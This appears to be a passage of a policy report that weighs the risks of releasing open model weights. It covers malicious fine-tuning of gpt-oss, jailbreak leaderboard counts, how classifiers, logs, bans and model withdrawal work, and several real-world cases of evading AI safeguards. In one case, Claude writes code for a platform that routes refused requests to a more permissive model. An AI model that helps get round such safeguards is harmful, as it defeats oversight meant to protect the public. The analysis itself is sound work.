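Z.ai retrained its own model with its own staff and tools, so GLM-5.3 doesn't by itself show what an outsider can do. Cursor's work on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a model with just over a trillion weights, does show this. Cursor is an American company that makes a programming tool, and it had no part in creating K2.5. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company turned K2.5 into its own coding model, Composer 2. Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large dataset, mostly of code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in its product, updating all of the weights. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on a standard test of fixing software in several languages, which the report describes as comparable to the best systems of the time.

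Cursor's executives said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. Cursor's own training accounted for the rest, about three times as much. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, began from the same weights and ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. An outsider with enough money can therefore modify an open model more or less as its developer can, and may even spend more on it.

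Cursor is not a typical outsider, though, because it had a research team, a stock of real programming problems and a great many GPUs. But other people seem able to buy quite a few of these things. Moonshot said that Cursor had accessed K2.5 through a reinforcement-learning platform hosted by another company, Fireworks, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Interconnects points out that nobody can copy training environments, or the infrastructure to run them at scale, from a finished model. But it also describes a growing trade in environments, with American data companies selling to Chinese laboratories. A lawful start-up could buy from these suppliers. A criminal group might find it harder to justify an order for exercises in breaking into hospital networks, although exercises in defending them would teach many of the same skills.

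Skilled staff may not stay scarce either. PostTrainBench tests whether an AI agent can do this kind of work by running experiments to improve another model. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 and GLM-5.3 scored 39.8. The benchmark is a long way from retraining a model with 753 billion weights, but the scores suggest open models will supply some of the expertise needed to modify open models.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

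The evidence so far is about companies that wanted better programmers. Before deciding whether to publish gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers deliberately trained it for harm to find out how dangerous it could become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who knows machine learning, can collect specialised data, has good reinforcement-learning software and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but who couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training system, which is probably better than anything such an attacker would have.

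They first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests held steady. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on public and internal material, some of which they say took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. Scores rose on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had improved. The trained model did better than the human expert baseline on long written answers about biological threats. It remained worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which is closer to what goes wrong in practice, even though some of the training had targeted that skill.

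The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to fall short of its "High" risk level. The biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals. The trained gpt-oss beat it by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In a separate set of tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two scored about the same, and gpt-oss was three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the best of the open models, which also included Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, but often by margins too small to matter.

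OpenAI had tried to keep dangerous biology out of gpt-oss's training data. To check whether this had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The developers had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. Once the researchers had trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology. Halving some of the datasets evidently removed too little to matter. The researchers also inferred, more reassuringly, that an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting the missing material back.

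The cyber training achieved very little. It used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, which required chaining many steps together, both models scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints. Other methods added no more than four percentage points. The researchers extrapolated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code on a private machine might accept that, but 367 attempts on a live network would be hard to hide.

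This seems to conflict with the result for GLM-5.3, where further training more than doubled the score for building exploits. Wallace and colleagues' explanation of their own result probably accounts for much of the difference. Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Training on a few hundred security puzzles doesn't fix those problems, but Z.ai's long and varied tasks were designed to. If this explanation is right, narrow training in attack techniques adds little until a model is good at sustained work in general, which takes a large training programme to improve. The two models also differed before the training, and Z.ai has not said what its programme cost, so it may have cost far more than the seven-figure budget that OpenAI allowed its attacker.

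The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The training sets were small and included no real-world examples of previously unknown flaws, and the tools were basic. The competing open models weren't trained in the same way, so the study understated what an attacker could already have made from them. OpenAI was also assessing a model it was considering for release, although it published its method and results, including the unflattering ones. The study remains the most careful attempt to act out premise (1) from an attacker's side, but it is now well over a year old. It measured one model that was weak at long tasks, and later open models have improved most at those tasks.

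### From the lone novice to the state

How much the weights add for a given group depends on what that group could do without them. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing a potential attacker: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Money is the easiest to put into a formula. Let B be a group's budget, T the cost of substantial further training and P the cost of building a comparable model from nothing. The weights make the biggest difference to groups for which

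T ≤ B < P.

A group with a budget between T and P could not have built the model, but it can afford to reshape it. P, the cost of building a leading model, is hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's assumption of a seven-figure sum is a starting point for T, the cost of reshaping one, but the true cost may be much higher for gains like GLM-5.3's. A group with less than T can only use the model as it is, strip out its refusals, or wait for someone else to improve it. A group with more than P could build its own model, but saves time and money by starting from an existing one.

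| Group | What it can do with the weights itself | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Run a small model, or a copy that someone else has altered | Answers without refusals, but no new skills |
| Skilled individual or small criminal group | Remove refusals, fine-tune lightly, rent GPUs for a large model | A private tool that no provider can see |
| Well-funded organisation, or a state without a leading AI developer | Retrain the model on a large scale | A foundation it could not have built |
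| State with leading AI developers | Retrain the model, or build another | Time and money |

By this estimate, the weights add most for well-funded organisations and middling states, followed by skilled individuals and small groups. They add least for lone novices, who can do little with them, and for leading states, which could do a great deal anyway. This ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured the gains. It also compares gains per attacker, and a small gain spread over very many novices could still matter more in total.

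Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, published in June 2026, the week after GLM-5.2 came out, has evidence about the second group. Criminals had been buying ready-made malicious chatbots and stolen access to closed models from one another. An analyst at the security company Halcyon said they could now download GLM-5.2 and build their own. But Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, said that many of the AI-written exploits researchers had found in use weren't very good, and that attackers' skill in using these models hadn't caught up with their ambitions. Baker spoke before GLM-5.3 came out, so his remark describes what criminals could do with a weaker model.

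*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, concludes that the risk from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing and expertise. Z.ai has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the hardware figures support it. The framework also includes the main objection, that people can pass on a harmful version just as they pass on copies without refusals.

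People have certainly shared altered versions of small models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that researchers have also found text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. These image generators run on an ordinary gaming computer. Most people who use the altered versions didn't make them and wouldn't know how.

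Copies of the largest models spread more slowly for two reasons. Someone who can't pay for sixteen GPUs can't use a copy of GLM-5.3 unless a business hosts it for them. And anyone who has spent millions of dollars training a model to attack banks has good reason to keep it secret, because defenders could study a public copy and rivals could use it. Hobbyists share models with refusals removed because doing so costs them almost nothing and earns them some recognition. A ransomware gang or an intelligence service probably wouldn't share its model, though it could still leak.

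Know-how spreads more easily than either. Cursor published its method, Z.ai published its training software, and hosting companies publish explanations for their customers. Wallace and colleagues withheld the weights of their harmful models and described the training only in outline. But most companies that retrain models have no reason to be so careful, because they are trying to improve a model's programming or its usefulness as a research assistant.

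That is probably how most new skills will reach people who can't train a model themselves. In June 2026 a novice with a copy of GLM-5.2 could not make it twice as good at building exploits. By September the novice could download a model that was twice as good, because Z.ai had developed and published it.

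## Monitoring, blocking and withdrawing access

Premise (3) is that the developer of a closed model can control how people use it, and that the controls work. The developer has six main controls, all of which depend on the model running on machines the developer manages.

| Control | What the developer needs | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and trusted access | Reliable proof of who a customer is and what they do | Nothing, since anyone can pass on a copy |
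| Input and output classifiers | Every request to pass through its own machines | Filters that users can leave out |
| Logs and investigations | Stored conversations and people to study them | Logs at hosting companies, if they keep any |
| Account bans | A way to link accounts to the same person | Bans by hosting companies |
| Patches | Knowledge of the weakness | New versions that users may ignore |
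| Withdrawal | Sole possession of the weights | An end to the developer's own service only |

Premise (2) is therefore true almost by definition for anyone running a private copy. How much a developer gives up by publishing the weights depends on how well its controls worked beforehand.

### Checking who the customer is

The strictest form of identity check is trusted access. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. DW reported that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

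The record of these models is good so far. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases, an attempt at distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. But Fable had been on sale for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic could only report the misuse it had found.

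Ordinary accounts are much easier to get. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, including China and Russia, but people there reach it through private networks that hide their location, or buy access from resellers. The resellers open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic linked one network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to Moonshot.

Stolen credentials are even harder to spot because they belong to a real customer with a clean record. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an API key from one victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic would have learned nothing about the thieves by vetting the key's owner, however carefully.

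Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers might one day extend trusted access to weights, giving certain weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Meta tried something like this with its first LLaMA model, which soon leaked. A developer that wrongly approves a user of a hosted service can limit the damage by cutting that user off, but a single untrustworthy recipient of weights can make them public permanently.

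### What filters catch and what they miss

A classifier here is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. When this happens on Fable 5, the user gets a notice, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the request.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow harmful ones, and a developer can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This leaves a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier unlocks only harmless or borderline help. A more serious jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful task, and a universal one unlocks a class of harmful tasks.

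Blocking can also hinder lawful users. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyze the attack with closed models, which misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The investigators used open-weight models instead.

Filters can restrict a biology project to weaker models, but they may not stop it. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher outside the US who had spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers had blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher had used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic judged that the help they gave was mostly clerical.

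In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the classifiers blocked almost none of the work. Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but this was expert work that could lead to painkillers as well as poisons. A filter often can't distinguish between those aims from the text alone. The company concluded that it could safely offer such abilities only to users it had vetted.

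### Jailbreaks and the weakest service

For a long time, testers could get past every company's safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time, based on developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested, though some had begun to take hours instead of minutes.

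By mid-2026 the best-guarded models had much stronger safeguards than the rest. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four closed models under the same conditions. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. Experts put together another 500. The team tried the candidates on harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

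| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | In 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Finding a candidate that works costs roughly the price of testing one divided by the share that work. For Grok, 63 in 1,000 is about one in 16, so $58 works out to less than $4 per candidate. The estimate assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would also need time and skill, and an expert would waste fewer attempts.

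A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is secure. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true share that work could be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 might work on Fable or Sol even though the test found none. Timm and colleagues also left out the often more powerful methods that adjust an attack according to the model's replies. Still, a gap between 385 and zero in the same test is far too large to be due to chance.

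The gap comes mostly from how much work the companies have put in. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, reports that other companies' products already use defences against every weakness found. xAI had evidently fixed some of these weaknesses. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas.

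If several closed models are capable enough for a given attack, the share of attackers stopped by their controls depends mainly on the model with the weakest controls, because an attacker needs only one that will comply. Anthropic investigated a reseller whose platform served dozens of life-science researchers. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform automatically sent it to a more permissive model from another company. Claude had written much of the code for this because the developer described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

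### Logs, investigations and bans

Filters mostly check a conversation as it happens. Logs let investigators connect many conversations, which matters because people hiding what they are doing often split up their work. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, spreading the work over many sessions so that no single one revealed the group's purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, and its investigators eventually connected the accounts and banned them. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

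Investigation also uncovered the work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic described five cases in September 2026, including the bird flu and toxin projects. In another, virologists seeking to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible had used the platform that rerouted refused requests. Their project was planned for a military research institute. In the fifth, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a whole grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

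Anthropic banned the accounts and shared some of its findings with governments and other AI companies. It did not name the researchers or claim that they intended harm, and it said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude. The cases do show that a closed developer can discover this kind of work. CBS News noted that this was possible partly because Claude runs on a system Anthropic oversees. If the same scientists had used an open model in their own laboratory, probably nobody outside it would have known.

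The bans were less effective. In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the virologists' platform, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers who used the platform kept reaching Claude through companies with a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which the provider doesn't store the conversations. Lawful businesses want such arrangements to protect confidential information, but they leave investigators with very little to examine.

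A banned person still loses time and money, and the ban may interrupt an attack at a bad moment for the attacker. Bans work best against people who can't easily get another account. They work less well against state-backed groups and professional criminals, who can easily buy new accounts from resellers.

Ban counts don't measure how much misuse goes undetected. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many it missed. A rise in bans could mean better detection or more attackers.

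### Patching and withdrawing Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order also covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

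In technical terms, revocation worked as promised. Within hours, a company withdrew a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in 2025, it replaced one version with another, but this time customers lost the model entirely, though they could still use older ones.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. The new classifier also raised more false alarms in routine programming work. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

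It is doubtful that the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but if its tests are right, the withdrawal on 12 June barely hindered attackers and deprived lawful customers of the company's best model. The order was also enforceable only because Anthropic could switch the model off. The US government could not have withdrawn Moonshot's Kimi models in the same way, because Moonshot publishes their weights.

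The episode is good evidence that a closed developer can withdraw a model, but weaker evidence that this power will be used well. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify a recall and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Some critics suspected that the government was punishing the company, which had refused the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, mentions the risk that the government might switch the models off again whenever it sees fit. A hospital or firm that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't face that risk, because nobody can take back the weights from any user, including a criminal.

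A more basic limit is that a developer can't patch a weakness until it knows about it. Amazon found and reported one, and Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks. A criminal with a working jailbreak has no reason to report it, so the developer must find it in the logs or wait for someone else to discover it.

### If someone steals the weights

All six controls fail if somebody steals the weights. The thief could then run and modify the model as freely as an open-weight one, and could cheaply remove its refusals.

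Let q be the chance that this happens and that the weights then spread widely. The share of would-be attackers whom a closed model's controls stop falls from c to

(1 − q) × c + q × o,

where o is the share whom an open model's remaining safeguards would stop. If o is close to zero, a 10% chance of theft takes a tenth off the value of the controls. That isn't a large loss on average, but it would come all at once and be permanent.

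Nobody has a good estimate of q. The leak of LLaMA is a poor guide, because Meta had sent the weights to many outside researchers. A company that keeps its weights to itself is less likely to lose them, although Anthropic also sells Fable through three cloud companies, so copies probably run in several companies' data centres. An intelligence service that stole a model would most likely keep it secret, so there would be few new attackers, even if each was dangerous. Distillation is a slower kind of leak that copies some of a model's skills without its weights or safeguards.

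### How far premise (3) is true

Closed controls work better in some cases than in others, so c varies. It is probably high for someone who needs an ability that only the best-guarded models have. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and trusted access keeps the riskiest version of Anthropic's model away from the public. In July 2026, c was low for someone who needed only what Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro could do, unless they lacked the skill or patience to look for a jailbreak. It is lower still for work that looks like ordinary science or programming, and for groups that can buy new accounts as fast as a company closes them.

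Even leaky controls can matter a good deal. Leave aside the benefits to defenders for a moment. With N would-be attackers, N × (1 − c) get through on a closed model and N × (1 − o) on an open one, so publishing the weights multiplies the harm by

(1 − o) / (1 − c).

If o is zero, publishing the weights increases harm more when the closed controls are more effective. Publication doubles the harm if those controls stop half of the attackers, makes it ten times as large if they stop 90%, and adds only about 5% if they stop 5%.

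So premise (3) is true of some developers and largely false of others. Releasing Fable's weights would remove controls that demonstrably hold back many people. Releasing Grok 4.5's weights would have removed much weaker filters, along with logs, bans and the power to withdraw the model, and these other controls may matter more than the filters did.

### Hosting companies and licences

Some oversight remains after publication, because many people use open models through a hosting company, which can keep logs, add filters and ban customers much as a closed developer can. This matters most for the biggest models.

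A host can also choose not to police how its customers use a model. Abliteration.ai, a start-up that sells access to an altered GLM-5.3, lets customers set up their own guardrails and is working on ways to prevent violence. But it had not yet introduced robust identity checks by September 2026, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The developer of an open model depends on each of its many hosts to enforce rules that a closed developer could enforce itself.

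Licences give the developer some influence over hosts and over companies that build products on the model. These firms can be identified and sued, and most would rather comply than go to court. A licence does little against firms that the relevant courts cannot reach. Anthropic's terms prohibit unauthorised distillation, yet the company attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. To enforce a licence against an anonymous person using the model on a laptop, the developer would first have to discover the breach.

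### Model libraries

Most people download open models from a library. The largest, Hugging Face, can delete files and ban the people who upload them. Its content policy forbids sexual content made without consent, as well as material meant to generate malicious code (quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, 2026).

Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly for years. In an early case, it removed two models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. In July 2025, Transformer sent the company links to models for making sexual images of celebrities. The company removed only some of them and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. When Stokel-Walker (2026) examined hacking tools in November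 2026 for *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but thousands of models with their safeguards stripped out were still available.

One difficulty is deciding which models break the rules. A model that never refuses can write malware, but it can also help a security researcher or write a crime novel, and its file looks much the same in each case. Some failures are harder to excuse. Hugging Face also runs Spaces, small web applications that let visitors use a model without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design*, published by AI Forensics in July 2026, reported that only 3% of the audited Spaces showed any sign of checking their outputs. AI Forensics also plainly asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did.

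Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) acknowledge in *Unmoderated by Design* that some of the audit's findings rely on an AI model's judgements and that they left out private Spaces. But Spaces run on the platform, where the company could check them. A week later, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically found Spaces able to make such images, so technical limits hardly explain the lack of moderation.

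### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can't see what a model is doing on someone else's computer, but some owners leave their models open to the whole internet. The security company SentinelOne and Censys, which maps internet-connected devices, spent 293 days looking for exposed copies of Ollama, a popular program for running open models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone.

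SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counts 175,108 such machines, or hosts, in 130 countries. The researchers saw more than a third of them only once, while about 23,000 appeared repeatedly and accounted for roughly three quarters of all observations. Nearly half of the hosts advertised the ability to use tools, such as running code or calling other software. Most ran fairly small models. The most common model family was Meta's Llama, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2.

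The researchers could also read some system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. According to a Reuters report that Newsmax carried in January 2026, these were visible for about a quarter of the models, and 7.5% of those could enable harm such as hacking, fraud, harassment and theft of personal data. That is about 2% of all the models observed, but the share could be higher or lower among the models whose prompts weren't visible. The researchers separately found at least 201 hosts with a standard "uncensored" prompt, which is a narrower category.

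A suspicious prompt isn't proof of a crime, since a security firm testing its own defences might write the same one. The sample is a more serious problem because it includes only people who exposed their machines, perhaps usually by accident. A careful criminal would leave Ollama on its default setting and never appear in the scan. The study therefore describes careless owners fairly well but provides very little evidence about how many people misuse open models in private.

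Exposed machines are a danger in themselves, because strangers can use them without paying or identifying themselves. Someone sending fraudulent emails could use another person's computer to write them, and any investigation would lead to the owner's address. The scan often could not show who was responsible for a host. Depending on the method, the researchers could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts. A cloud company can shut down a machine it rents out, but there is usually no company that can do the same to a computer in somebody's home.

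### Why deletion does not recall copies

A downloaded model is a complete copy that works without any contact with its source. Deleting the original from a library stops new downloads from that page but does not affect copies people already have. A model would go out of circulation only if every holder deleted it, because anyone who kept a copy could upload it again.

Suppose k people hold copies and each deletes theirs with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is p multiplied by itself k times, or

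p^k.

If 1,000 people hold copies of a model and each is independently 99% likely to delete theirs, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000. A popular model has far more holders, and the people a recall is aimed at are the least likely to cooperate.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000. The notice period was meant as a courtesy to the original uploaders, but it also gave users time to save copies. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. The people who reposted them had given them generic names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model and find its new location.

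*Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's examination of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that nobody can patch the copies already in use either, so a jailbreak that works on them today will work indefinitely. The developer can publish a safer version, and responsible companies will probably install it, but anyone who wants to exploit the weakness can keep using the old one.

Removal can still reduce casual use. Casper and colleagues note that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it, even though existing copies survive. The effect should be greatest for the biggest models. If every major host dropped Kimi K3, a person with only a laptop would lose access, but a group with a saved copy and twenty rented GPUs could keep running it. Someone who had already downloaded a model small enough to run on a laptop could also keep using it.

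## How far open models trail closed ones, and what the delay is worth

Nobody can recall published weights, so the risk depends heavily on what a model can do at release and how well prepared other people are by then. So far the most capable models have been closed, and open releases have mostly spread capabilities that closed models had some months earlier. In those months, defenders with access to the closed model can look for the weaknesses that attackers will later find with the open one.

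Anthropic relied on this delay in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated software exploits on its own. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, less than five months after the announcement. In the inequality N × (c − o) × H > D, a head start like this lowers H, the harm each attacker does, because defenders have fixed some of the flaws before the attacker arrives.

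How long the head start lasts depends on how far open models trail closed ones in capability. Most careful measurements of this lag concern cybersecurity, where a computer can check whether an attack worked.

### The British measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that performed similarly.

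One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight would normally take an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

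The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack. The models started with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 computers and had to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

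AISI estimates that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind overall, compared with 6 to 10 months for those it had tested internally through most of 2025. But V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the network attack. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber work even when it was new.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but this helps only if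 V4-Pro sometimes gets past the step where it usually stops.

AISI gives more weight to the short tasks than to the network attack, because it had only a few simulated networks. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or just lost track of a long job. The networks had no one defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier to attack than a well-run company's. But AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that April.

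### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 did not repeat it. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in the same simulated network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

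The gap was wider on ExploitBench. This test gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and awards partial credit for each stage of building an attack. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the final stage, getting the target to run the attacker's own code, on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 reached it on none.

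The two institutes didn't convert these results into a lag in months, which would depend on what counts as catching up. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that Mythos Preview had completed the simulated network in six of ten attempts. K3 came out about three months after Mythos Preview and completed it in one of ten. K3 was therefore about three months behind if a single success is enough, but it had not caught up if it has to succeed as often as Mythos Preview.

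GLM-5.3 came much closer. Kumari reported that in Anthropic's runs of ExploitBench, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. The 410 attempts were presumably ten at each of the 41 flaws. If so, a few easy flaws could account for most of both models' successes. On a harder Anthropic test, which requires taking full control of a program, Mythos scored 6%, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Kimi K3 scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware.

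CAISI's own tests put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The same article reports results from Irregular that look much worse for GLM-5.3, which completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The scenarios differed between the two assessments, so the fractions are only roughly comparable. They also compare GLM-5.3 with one of the best closed models then available, so they don't show how long ago closed models were at its level.

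Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single cyber score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165. By late October, the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by six to seven months, but warns that some scores come from only a few tests.

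### Why the estimates differ

| Measurement | Open model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None, since it fell below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
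| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
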